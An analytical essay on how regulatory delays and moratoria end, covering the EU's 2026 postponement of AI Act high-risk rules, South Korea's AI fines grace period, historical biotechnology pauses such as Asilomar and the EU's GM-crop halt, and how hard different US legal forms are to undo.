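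Sources give different dates for the law's adoption. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May, but neither the Parliament nor the Council had held its final vote by then. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the adoption on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, when the presidents of the two institutions signed it. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

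The whole process took 250 days, against more than three years for the AI Act itself. These are the main changes.

| | Rule | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August to 2 December 2026 |
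| Delayed | National test environments for new AI systems | From 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 |
| Weakened | Staff training | Companies must support it but need not reach any set level |
| Weakened | Definition of a safety component | Leaves out AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Weakened | Registering systems that their makers consider not high-risk | Kept, with fewer details |
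| Weakened | Medium-sized companies | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines |
| Left alone | The bans of February 2025 and the main duties for general-purpose models | Still apply |
| Left alone | Most technical requirements for high-risk systems | Apply from the new dates |
| Added | Ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Added | Powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Can inspect and fine companies over more AI systems |

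AI in machinery doesn't fit neatly into the table because it now comes mainly under the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission has to write matching requirements into that law by August 2028. Whether the move weakens protection depends on those requirements.

Lawmakers also restored some of what the Commission had wanted to remove. The Commission's proposal would have ended the training duty for companies and told governments to encourage training instead. It would also have let companies skip registering a system in a listed area, such as hiring, if they themselves had decided it was not high-risk. Civil society groups wrote to lawmakers in February 2026 to defend registration, and the EU's data protection authorities opposed both changes. The final law keeps a softened version of each duty.

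The deepfake ban covers realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material. A company also breaks the ban if its general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material. Companies had four months to prepare and no harmonised standard to rely on. That is more reasonable for a ban like this than for a long list of technical requirements, because a company knows without a standard that it must not sell an app for undressing people in photographs. It may well argue, though, about which precautions are reasonable.

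### A delay that also exempts

This delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also gives companies more time to qualify their systems for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company that has sold even one unit of a model before that date can go on selling identical units afterwards.

Suppose a company launches a program for screening job applicants in March 2027. It would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements before launch under the original date, but now it can sell the program indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

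Many AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long. But it gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027, and then to delay improvements that would bring a system under the rules. Lawmakers could have avoided this by postponing the duties but keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. Companies would then have had until December 2027 to make systems launched after the cut-off comply.

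### A readiness trigger or a fixed date

The Commission had instead proposed that the high-risk rules start after it formally confirmed that adequate support was available, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines. Systems in listed uses would have had to comply six months after that decision, and AI in products 12 months after it. If the Commission never made the decision, the rules would have applied on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

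Lawmakers removed the trigger and kept those final dates. The trigger could have made the delay shorter than the one they chose, but not longer. The table compares both versions with a trigger that has no final date, assuming that the Commission confirms readiness as soon as the standards arrive.

| Standards arrive | Commission's trigger | Fixed dates, as adopted | One year after the standards, no final date |
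|---|---|---|---|
| Early, on 1 February 2027 | Listed uses: 1 August 2027. Products: 1 February 2028 | Listed uses: 2 December 2027. Products: 2 August 2028 | 1 February 2028 |
| Late, on 1 October 2027 | Listed uses: 2 December 2027. Products: 2 August 2028 | The same | 1 October 2028 |
| Never | Listed uses: 2 December 2027. Products: 2 August 2028 | The same | Never |

If the standards arrive early, the fixed date protects job applicants four months later than the trigger would. If they arrive late, companies have only two months to use them before the rules for listed uses apply, under either the trigger or the fixed dates. If they never arrive, the EU will again face a deadline without standards, as it did in the summer of 2026.

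Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). This is a sensible reason. Under the trigger, a company selling hiring software could have had as little as six months' notice, and would have had to guess when the Commission would act. The Commission would also have had to define "adequate", and each side would have lobbied over the definition. Guidelines alone might have met that test, so the duties could have started before any technical standard came out.

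A trigger with no final date is much riskier. It lets whoever produces the tools decide whether the law ever applies, and experts from the companies that the AI Act will bind do much of the drafting of its standards. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the law might never apply, because a committee that works by consensus can keep disagreeing.

But the fixed dates don't speed up the standards. The amending regulation's preamble tells the Commission to ensure that support is ready "in due time", but nothing happens if it isn't. A stronger law would have required the Commission to write common specifications for anything the standards organisations had not finished by an earlier date, perhaps the end of 2026.

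### What each side wanted

According to Niestadt, business groups agreed that a delay was needed but disagreed on how to set the new dates. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers adopted. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance.

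Company size may explain part of this disagreement. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what the Act requires, so it mainly needs to know when the rules will apply. A firm with 15 employees needs someone to explain how to comply. Small firms that answered the Commission's consultation asked for guidance, tools and simpler compliance more than for legal changes. The European Digital SME Alliance called the proposal a step forward but doubted that simplification would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. It wanted governments to favour European suppliers in their purchasing.

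Consumer and rights groups opposed much of the package. The consumer federation BEUC objected to both the delay and the cuts to training and registration. Before the proposal came out, civil society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act. They had reason to worry, because once lawmakers reopen a law to change its dates, anyone can propose other changes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes did not go far enough and calls them "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and Brussels only gained time without fixing this. The delay did leave most of the requirements unchanged. But more time is a reasonable remedy if companies were struggling mainly because they had no standards. If the requirements themselves are excessive, lawmakers will have the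 same argument again in 2027, when companies can read the standards and work out the cost.

### Should lawmakers have split the proposal?

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, wanted lawmakers to separate the delay from the substantive changes, which would have let them pass the new dates quickly and take longer over the rest. The case for this is strong, because the August 2026 deadline was known and a dispute over any part of the package could have held up all of it. According to KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, the change on machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. If the dispute had lasted another week or two, the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August with no standards in place.

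Splitting the proposal could also have helped opponents of the cuts. Because the proposal combined the cuts with a delay that most members thought necessary, rejecting the weaker training duty could have meant losing the delay too.

The year before, the EU had tried separating a delay from changes in content, for rules that require companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The Commission proposed a postponement in February 2025, and Parliament and the Council approved it in about seven weeks. They then negotiated the content and by the end of the year had agreed to exempt most of the companies. A separate delay therefore doesn't protect a rule from being weakened, but it lets legislators vote on each question separately and gives the rule's defenders time to make their case.

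### An assessment that nobody made

The Commission defended not doing an impact assessment partly by saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But lawmakers later chose between at least two options, the trigger and the fixed dates. An assessment could have compared how many months of protection people would lose under each, and how much notice companies would get.

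The consultation was also short. The Commission spent four weeks gathering evidence on the whole digital package, received 513 responses, and published its proposals five weeks later. It had held three broader consultations that spring, which drew 718 responses in total, but that was before it had settled on the changes.

The Commission hoped to save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that (€222.75 million) came from removing companies' training duty, according to Niestadt's breakdown. The new dates for high-risk rules made up €68–204 million. Lawmakers kept a softened training duty, so the real saving will probably be smaller. The estimate also leaves out any cost to people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or loan while the rules are delayed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates one-sided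 and warns that other effects could outweigh them.

The Commission knew in April 2025 that the standards were late. If it had started work on a delay then, it would have had time to compare the options. By November 2025, it no longer had the months that a proper assessment would have taken.

The missing standards explain why the dates moved, but not the lower fines for medium-sized companies or the lighter training duty. Those changes fit better with the economic concerns of the time. The AI proposal was the seventh in a series of EU simplification packages, and others loosened rules on unrelated subjects such as farming and chemicals. Organised pressure from businesses contributed to both the delay and the cuts.

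### Britain's age checks

In Britain, a delay did end a rule, at least for a while. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography websites to check that their UK visitors were adults. Ministers first planned to start the checks in April 2018, then on 15 July 2019. A month before the second date, the government announced it would postpone them by about six more months because officials had failed to notify the European Commission of the guidance for websites, as EU law then required.

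That was a small mistake, and the government could have corrected it. But Boris Johnson became prime minister in July, and in October the new government dropped the checks, saying it would pursue the same aim through a broader law on online harm. The 2017 Act had left the start date to ministers, so they could abandon the checks without a vote in Parliament by never bringing them into force. Several companies that had built age-checking services took the government to court over their lost investment.

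The broader law, the Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023. It covers social media and search engines as well as pornography sites. Its maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, compared with £250,000 or 5% of turnover under the 2017 Act.

The new law also had a better way of setting dates. Most duties to protect children would begin only once codes of practice were in force, and the Act gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, 18 months to draft those codes. Ofcom met the deadline in April 2025, and the duties applied from 25 July. The Act thus combined a readiness trigger with a deadline for preparing the codes. It helped that Ofcom could write them itself and had nothing to gain from leaving them unfinished.

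The checks provoked a backlash once they started. Many people avoided them by using virtual private networks, which can make a visitor seem to be in another country. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but the government refused. The rule had come back broader and stricter, but six years after the date that ministers had abandoned, which was too late to protect children who grew up in those years.

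### South Korea's grace period

South Korea kept its start date but postponed fines. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI. Those that provide "high-impact" systems, in areas such as healthcare and lending, must also manage the risks and provide human oversight. The science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year, and that during that time it planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

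A grace period has advantages over a delay. The duties already exist, so a hospital buying an AI system can require compliance in its contract. Officials find out which rules confuse people before they have to punish anyone. Companies that comply early are also meeting a legal duty. When the EU delayed its high-risk rules, companies that had prepared early had paid for work their competitors could put off.

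The obvious risk of a grace period is that companies do nothing until the fines begin. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would not deter a large company, so delaying it gives up little. The example therefore doesn't show how companies would behave while waiting for fines of many millions of dollars.

A grace period would have solved only part of the EU's problem, because a manufacturer that needs an inspector's certificate cannot lawfully sell its product without one, even if nobody fines it. But most systems in the Act's listed uses don't need an outside inspector. For hiring software, the EU could have started the simpler duties, such as telling applicants that a system is in use, in August 2026 and postponed fines and the technical requirements until the standards were ready. Applicants would have had some protection in the meantime.

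### When delay leads to repeal

Some delayed rules are later repealed, as in Colorado, and others take effect. A good reason for a delay doesn't guarantee that the rule will take effect. Britain's 2019 delay had a specific cause and a simple remedy, but a new government had other plans and dropped the checks.

The default outcome if nobody acts matters more. Britain's age checks could start only if a minister acted, so inaction was enough to stop them. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, will apply from 2 December 2027 unless lawmakers amend the Act again. This makes outright repeal fairly unlikely, although lawmakers agreed to a delay in 2026.

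A delay is also more dangerous if companies stop preparing, as Colorado's postponements encouraged them to do. The EU's exemption for systems already on the market adds to the danger, because a second delay would exempt more systems. New standards could encourage companies to keep preparing by giving them something to invest in before the rules apply.

If a second delay took 250 days, like the first, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027. A short law that changed only the dates could pass faster, so whether to delay again might remain undecided until the autumn. But the Commission should know by spring which standards will be late. It could then start writing common specifications for those subjects, which would give companies something to follow without moving the date again.

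## Biotechnology moratoria and how a pause ends

A moratorium on an activity stops the work while somebody writes the rules. The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules did the opposite by letting companies carry on in the meantime, and the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would have stopped the rule-making instead. Biology has had several moratoria on activities since 1974. One led to working rules within two years, and another has helped keep genetically modified crops out of most European fields for nearly 30 years.

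The word "moratorium" can be misleading. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan distinguishes a real pause, which lasts until some further analysis or decision, from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Asking the same questions of each case helps to tell the two apart.

| Case | Who imposed it | What stopped | What would end it | Who decided | What followed |
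|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists in the field | Two types of experiment | Knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | A scientists' meeting, then a US agency | Guidelines, later relaxed |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | City council | Riskier DNA experiments | Three months, extended by three | The council, advised by residents | A local law |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | A minority of governments | New approvals | New labelling rules, with no date | Nobody in particular | National bans |
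| Pathogen research in the US, 2014–17 | White House | Federal money for some experiments | A new review policy | Federal officials | Case-by-case review |
| Pathogen research in the US, 2025–26 | White House | Federal money for dangerous experiments | A new policy, due in 120 days | Federal officials | A lasting funding ban |
| Embryo research in the UK, 1984–90 | No general pause | Work on embryos past 14 days | An Act of Parliament | MPs in a free vote | A legal limit, still in force |

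### The scientists' pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources, such as an animal gene inserted into a bacterium. By 1973 researchers could do this with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. Its eleven signatories admitted that the risk was possible rather than demonstrated. They included Herbert Boyer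 and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, so the people asking for the pause would also have to observe it.

The letter also set out a plan for ending the pause. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. The plan included an international meeting early the next year to review the evidence.

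In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They concluded that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Protection would be stricter at the start and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with highly dangerous organisms and with genes for toxins. The NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules as soon as the meeting closed, ending the pause after seven months.

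The NIH published full guidelines in the summer of 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical and a biological rating. The physical rating ran from P1, which was ordinary good laboratory practice, through P3, where lower air pressure kept air from flowing out of the laboratory, to P4, with airlocks and showers on exit. The biological rating, from EK1 to EK3, described how poorly the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. At EK2, about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive.

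Scientists at Asilomar realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Using these strains would lower the risk without stopping the research, which made it easier to end the pause. If a pause produces no such safeguard, people still have to choose between accepting the risk and giving up the research.

The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, but private laboratories followed them voluntarily. Cook-Deegan found no violations of the 1974 pause and two violations of the later guidelines, one of them accidental. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. The committee met every three months, while rival laboratories competed hour by hour. The researchers destroyed their bacteria and repeated the work with a certified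 carrier, which was less safe than the first.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

Almost everyone at Asilomar was a scientist. A few lawyers attended, along with 16 reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Critics at the time objected to experts controlling decisions that affected everyone. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* linked the public's distrust to earlier failures of technology, such as industrial pollution and nuclear power, and argued that visible disagreement among the scientists had added to that distrust.

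The agenda was also narrow. The statement devotes pages to laboratory coats, air filters and bacterial strains but only mentions that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later. It does not deal with the ethics of altering human genes. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in its early days, told The Harvard Crimson (*Testing 'God's Law'*) that the debate "completely ignored" deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

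This narrowness probably helped the scientists agree in four days. They could test whether a bacterium survived outside a laboratory, but they couldn't settle by experiment whether people should alter human genes. The subjects they left out came up again in 1980, when the leaders of three US religious federations wrote to President Carter that no government body was adequately overseeing genetic engineering or its ethics. A month later a Los Angeles doctor, Martin Cline, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. The NIH committee then had to extend its reviews to gene therapy, using guidelines that weren't written for patients.

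Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say. Harvard planned a laboratory for the research there, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months.

The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted supporters and opponents on it as well as neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this because it would set the two camps against each other. He chose residents without a position to defend. They included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Like a jury, they heard both sides, meeting twice a week for about four months.

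After around 75 hours of testimony, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted nearly all of the board's advice. The city's additions to the NIH's rules included safety training for the people doing the research and, according to the National Library of Medicine, seats for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw it.

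The council had split 5 to 4 over the pause but agreed unanimously on how to end it. The residents had no stake in the research, which probably made their conclusion more persuasive to a suspicious city. Colorado's task force instead seated the opposing interests, which makes sense when a deal has to hold among organised groups. In Cambridge the main question was whether neighbours could trust the scientists' account of the risk, and a jury of residents suits that kind of question better.

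### Why the guidelines loosened

By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. None became law. According to Cook-Deegan, this was because the NIH committee was working, scientists increasingly agreed that the danger was low, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard against legislation.

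The bills helped Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, because researchers who disliked the guidelines could see that Congress might impose something worse. He was also lucky that the San Francisco breach did not become public until September 1977. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out that spring, Congress might have passed a more centralised and less flexible law.

The 1976 guidelines included a procedure for amending them, but the first big revision took until December 1978. The revised guidelines broadened the advisory committee, which gained 14 new members that month, including six who were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The committee now considered proposed changes in a public session before the director decided on them.

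A further revision in January 1980 lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. The looser rules seem to owe more to new evidence about the risks than to scientists' self-interest, although scientists gained from them and had a large part in writing them. Tests had shown that the weakened strains were as safe as their designers hoped, and researchers had found that bacteria exchange genes in nature anyway. The Asilomar statement had also promised revision in either direction. We don't know whether the system could have tightened its rules, because the evidence never required it.

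### The EU's halt on modified crops

After 1998 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops, although no law required it to. If any government objected to an application, approval needed a weighted majority of member states. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Other governments also wanted a more cautious approach, and the Commission was reluctant to push applications through against them. The public was wary of official assurances about food after the "mad cow" crisis of 1996.

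The five governments had therefore named a condition but no date, and nobody had the job of declaring it met. The EU passed a stricter approval law in 2001 and rules on labelling and tracing in 2003, but several governments kept voting against approvals. In May 2004 ministers were deadlocked over a type of sweet maize, so the Commission approved it alone. That approval ended the halt, but it only let companies import the maize as food and did not allow farmers to grow it.

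The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU replied that there was no moratorium. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that there had been one, from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. The panel also found that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether modified crops were safe.

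The ruling did little to bring the crops into European fields. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one more modified crop for cultivation, a starch potato in 2010, and its maker soon withdrew it. Member states had first held up approvals by refusing to vote for them, but a 2015 law gave them the right to ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety, such as farming policy or land use. Seventeen countries banned it on all or most of their land, as did some regions in other countries.

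The halt lasted because its supporters never had to win a vote to continue it, whereas anyone who wanted approvals had to build a majority each time. Opponents of modified crops may well regard the result as a success, and many European voters agreed with them. But the EU never debated a ban as such in those years, and plant breeders could not tell what evidence would be enough for approval.

Gene editing reopened the question because it can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the old law covered edited plants too, and the Commission proposed a separate law in 2023. Parliament accepted the Council's version on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026), and it became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026).

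The regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), explains that the EU will treat these plants much like ordinary crops. Plants with other changes fall into category 2 and face stricter requirements. Member states may still restrict or ban growing them, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, and organic farmers may not use edited plants at all. Lawmakers found it easier to exempt some plants from the old rules than to renegotiate them. The new rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so the first crops to benefit will arrive about 30 years after the halt began.

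### Two pauses on pathogen research

Some laboratories alter viruses or other pathogens in ways that could make them more dangerous, usually to learn how natural outbreaks might develop. This is often called gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and asked scientists who already had funding for them to pause voluntarily.

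The pause was to last until the government had a new policy. A federal advisory board made recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The NIH lifted the pause that December, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before it funded them. The pause lasted over three years, compared with seven months for recombinant DNA. It had a clear end condition and people assigned to meet it, but no binding deadline.

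In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy and gave institutions a year to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that universities had prepared for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The timing had more to do with the change of administration than with any fault exposed during the year of preparation. Institutions that had prepared on time had reason to wonder whether preparing for the next policy would be worthwhile.

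The order also began a second pause. According to PolicyRisk's summary, agencies had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the US at least until the new policy was complete. Institutions that broke the rules risked losing federal life-science grants for up to five years. This time the order set a deadline of 2 September 2025, which officials missed.

Supporters of tighter control were just as unhappy with the delay. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the White House to be late. The officials responsible faced no consequences for missing the date. Critics of the research feared that no meaningful restrictions would follow, while scientists whose work had stopped did not know whether or when it could resume.

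The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. This was 441 days after the order, more than three and a half times the time the order had allowed. The policy says that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and it bars federal money for the areas it defines as the most dangerous, so the suspension has become a ban for those areas (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The NIH was still working with other agencies on how to implement the policy fully when it announced it on 28 July (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

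The new policy also changes how officials decide what is covered. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, but the new test is the potential consequences of the work, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This can catch a dangerous project that a list would miss. It also needs more judgement, and two reviewers can disagree about consequences much more easily than about whether a virus is on a list. That fits awkwardly with the White House's earlier promise, in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), to "discourage subjective interpretation" of the rules.

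### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised in a laboratory, was born in England in 1978. The same method gave scientists embryos to study. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. Most of its members were neither scientists nor doctors.

The committee reported in 1984. It treated embryo research as a moral question on which people would keep disagreeing, and sought rules that most could tolerate. It recommended requiring a licence from a public authority for research and banning anyone from keeping an embryo alive for research beyond 14 days. Around that time, the embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that is the first sign of the body's layout, and can usually no longer split into twins. Three members recorded their opposition to all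 embryo research in the report.

Warnock defended the 14-day limit partly because it was easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, and everyone can keep and examine records (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). A limit tied to an embryo's ability to feel pain, for example, would have left inspectors arguing over each case.

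Parliament took six more years to pass a law. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, with lay members as well as experts. It had no legal powers, but it inspected clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit. In 1989 it changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority to remind ministers that it was supposed to be temporary.

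The government then drafted two versions of the key clause, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence. In April 1990 MPs voted without party instructions and chose licensed research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the limit law and created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

The order of these steps helped. By 1990 MPs had five years of inspections to consider, whereas in 1985 they had only the committee's proposals. Scientists and patients had also used those years to campaign for the research. Opponents got a straight vote on a ban and lost, so they could not easily claim that anyone had kept the question from them. The HFEA could then decide on individual projects without going back to Parliament, which has updated the Act only once, according to PoliticsHome.

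The United States handled the same technology very differently. In 1974 Congress stopped federally funded research on living fetuses until a commission had advised on it. The commission's advice became regulations that allowed most of the research but required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any IVF project before it could receive federal money. In 1980 the board's budget went to a new bioethics commission, and the board ceased to exist. Without a board to review IVF projects, the government could not fund them until 1993. Cook-Deegan describes this as a ban.

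The US moratorium only withheld government money, so private clinics carried on. A congressional research office observed in 1988 that by withholding money, the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. As a result, it knew little about what the clinics were doing. Britain never stopped the research and had inspectors in its laboratories.

### Was 14 days ever a real limit?

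Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics in Oslo, doubts that the British limit deserves much credit. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she says that when the committee proposed it, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a few days, so it restricted hardly anyone. Scientists began asking for a longer limit when they came close to reaching it.

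She is right about the number. But the limit hardly constrained researchers until 2016, when two teams reported keeping embryos alive for nearly two weeks, so the decades before then cannot show that a clear limit withstands pressure. The licensing system is better evidence, since it constrained clinics and laboratories from the start. The limit has also held for the past ten years, when it did constrain research. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*, laboratories today destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the technology fails.

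Calls to extend the limit on embryo research have grown. When the Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, first discussed an extension after the 2016 results, its former chair thought Parliament was unlikely to act without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case" (Nuffield Foundation, *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*). The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended raising the Dutch limit to 28 days (Bristows, *Human embryo research*). The HFEA proposed the same limit for Britain in 2024 (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

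On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics went slightly further and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The extra time would let scientists study how the brain and spinal cord begin to form, which might help explain miscarriages and some disabilities. Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a time limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist, welcomed the idea. Smajdor objected that the scientists promising these benefits stand to gain themselves.

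The proposal would keep a number in law but lose some of Warnock's simplicity, because an inspector would have to know each project's limit as well as the general one. If laboratories cannot yet keep embryos alive for 30 days, the new limit would also, like the first, be set before they could reach it. Only Parliament can make the change, which is slow but means scientists must persuade people outside their field.

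### Conditions for a pause that ends in rules

The 1974 pause had advantages that other pauses may not have. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on the same funder, and the danger turned out to be small. The pause is a good precedent for starting strictly and relaxing later. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for tightening rules as evidence of harm grows.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gain-of-function research was among its examples of work that society had paused before. Like the 1974 letter, it set a task for the pause, in this case writing shared safety protocols. But most of its signatories did not train such models, and the letter gave no particular body the power to decide when the protocols were good enough. The leading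 developers did not pause training.

A pause needs such a body, with funding that continues after the initial attention fades. The American IVF ban resulted from the lack of a committee, and the EU's halt outlived its stated condition partly because nobody had authority to declare the condition met. The body also needs to produce something practical, such as containment levels and licences, which let most work resume. A report on whether the work is acceptable may only restart the argument.

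What happens after a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. The Cambridge moratorium lapsed after three months unless the council voted to extend it, so researchers had a reason to delay and the moratorium's supporters did not. Under the 2025 order, the research stayed suspended no matter how late officials were, which gave its opponents a reason to delay.

Provisional rules can reduce that problem. After Asilomar, scientists worked under strict interim guidelines for over a year, so research continued under controls even though the final text was late. A legislature could similarly design a pause so that strict temporary rules apply automatically if the permanent ones are late. Some experiments may be too dangerous to restart under temporary rules. For those, lawmakers would do better to vote openly on a ban, as British MPs did in 1990, than to call it a moratorium and set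 no end date.

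## Crypto rules and the choice of legal form

Governments can usually choose among several legal forms when they make a rule, and the quickest to adopt are mostly the easiest to reverse. Both US pauses on pathogen research were White House decisions, so President Trump could discard the Biden administration's policy and begin a new pause without a vote in Congress. Cryptocurrencies, digital tokens that people can trade without a bank, are a good case for comparing legal forms because governments have regulated them through many of these forms.

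### Who can undo each form

The table ranks the main legal forms in the United States from easiest to hardest to undo. Courts can also strike down any of the first four.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff guidance | The agency | Publish a withdrawal |
| Executive order | The president | Sign another order |
| Agency rule | The agency | Propose the change, take public comments and give reasons that satisfy a court |
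| Agency rule, soon after adoption | Congress and the president | Pass a resolution by simple majority |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Pass a new law, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators |
| Treaty | Each member, for itself | Give notice and leave |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because the filibuster lets a minority block them. Budget bills are an exception, so Congress could cut back the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits in 2025 with one party's votes.

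Agency rules can be harder to remove than a new administration expects. In 1981 the Reagan administration rescinded a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that regulators had not justified the change, partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone.

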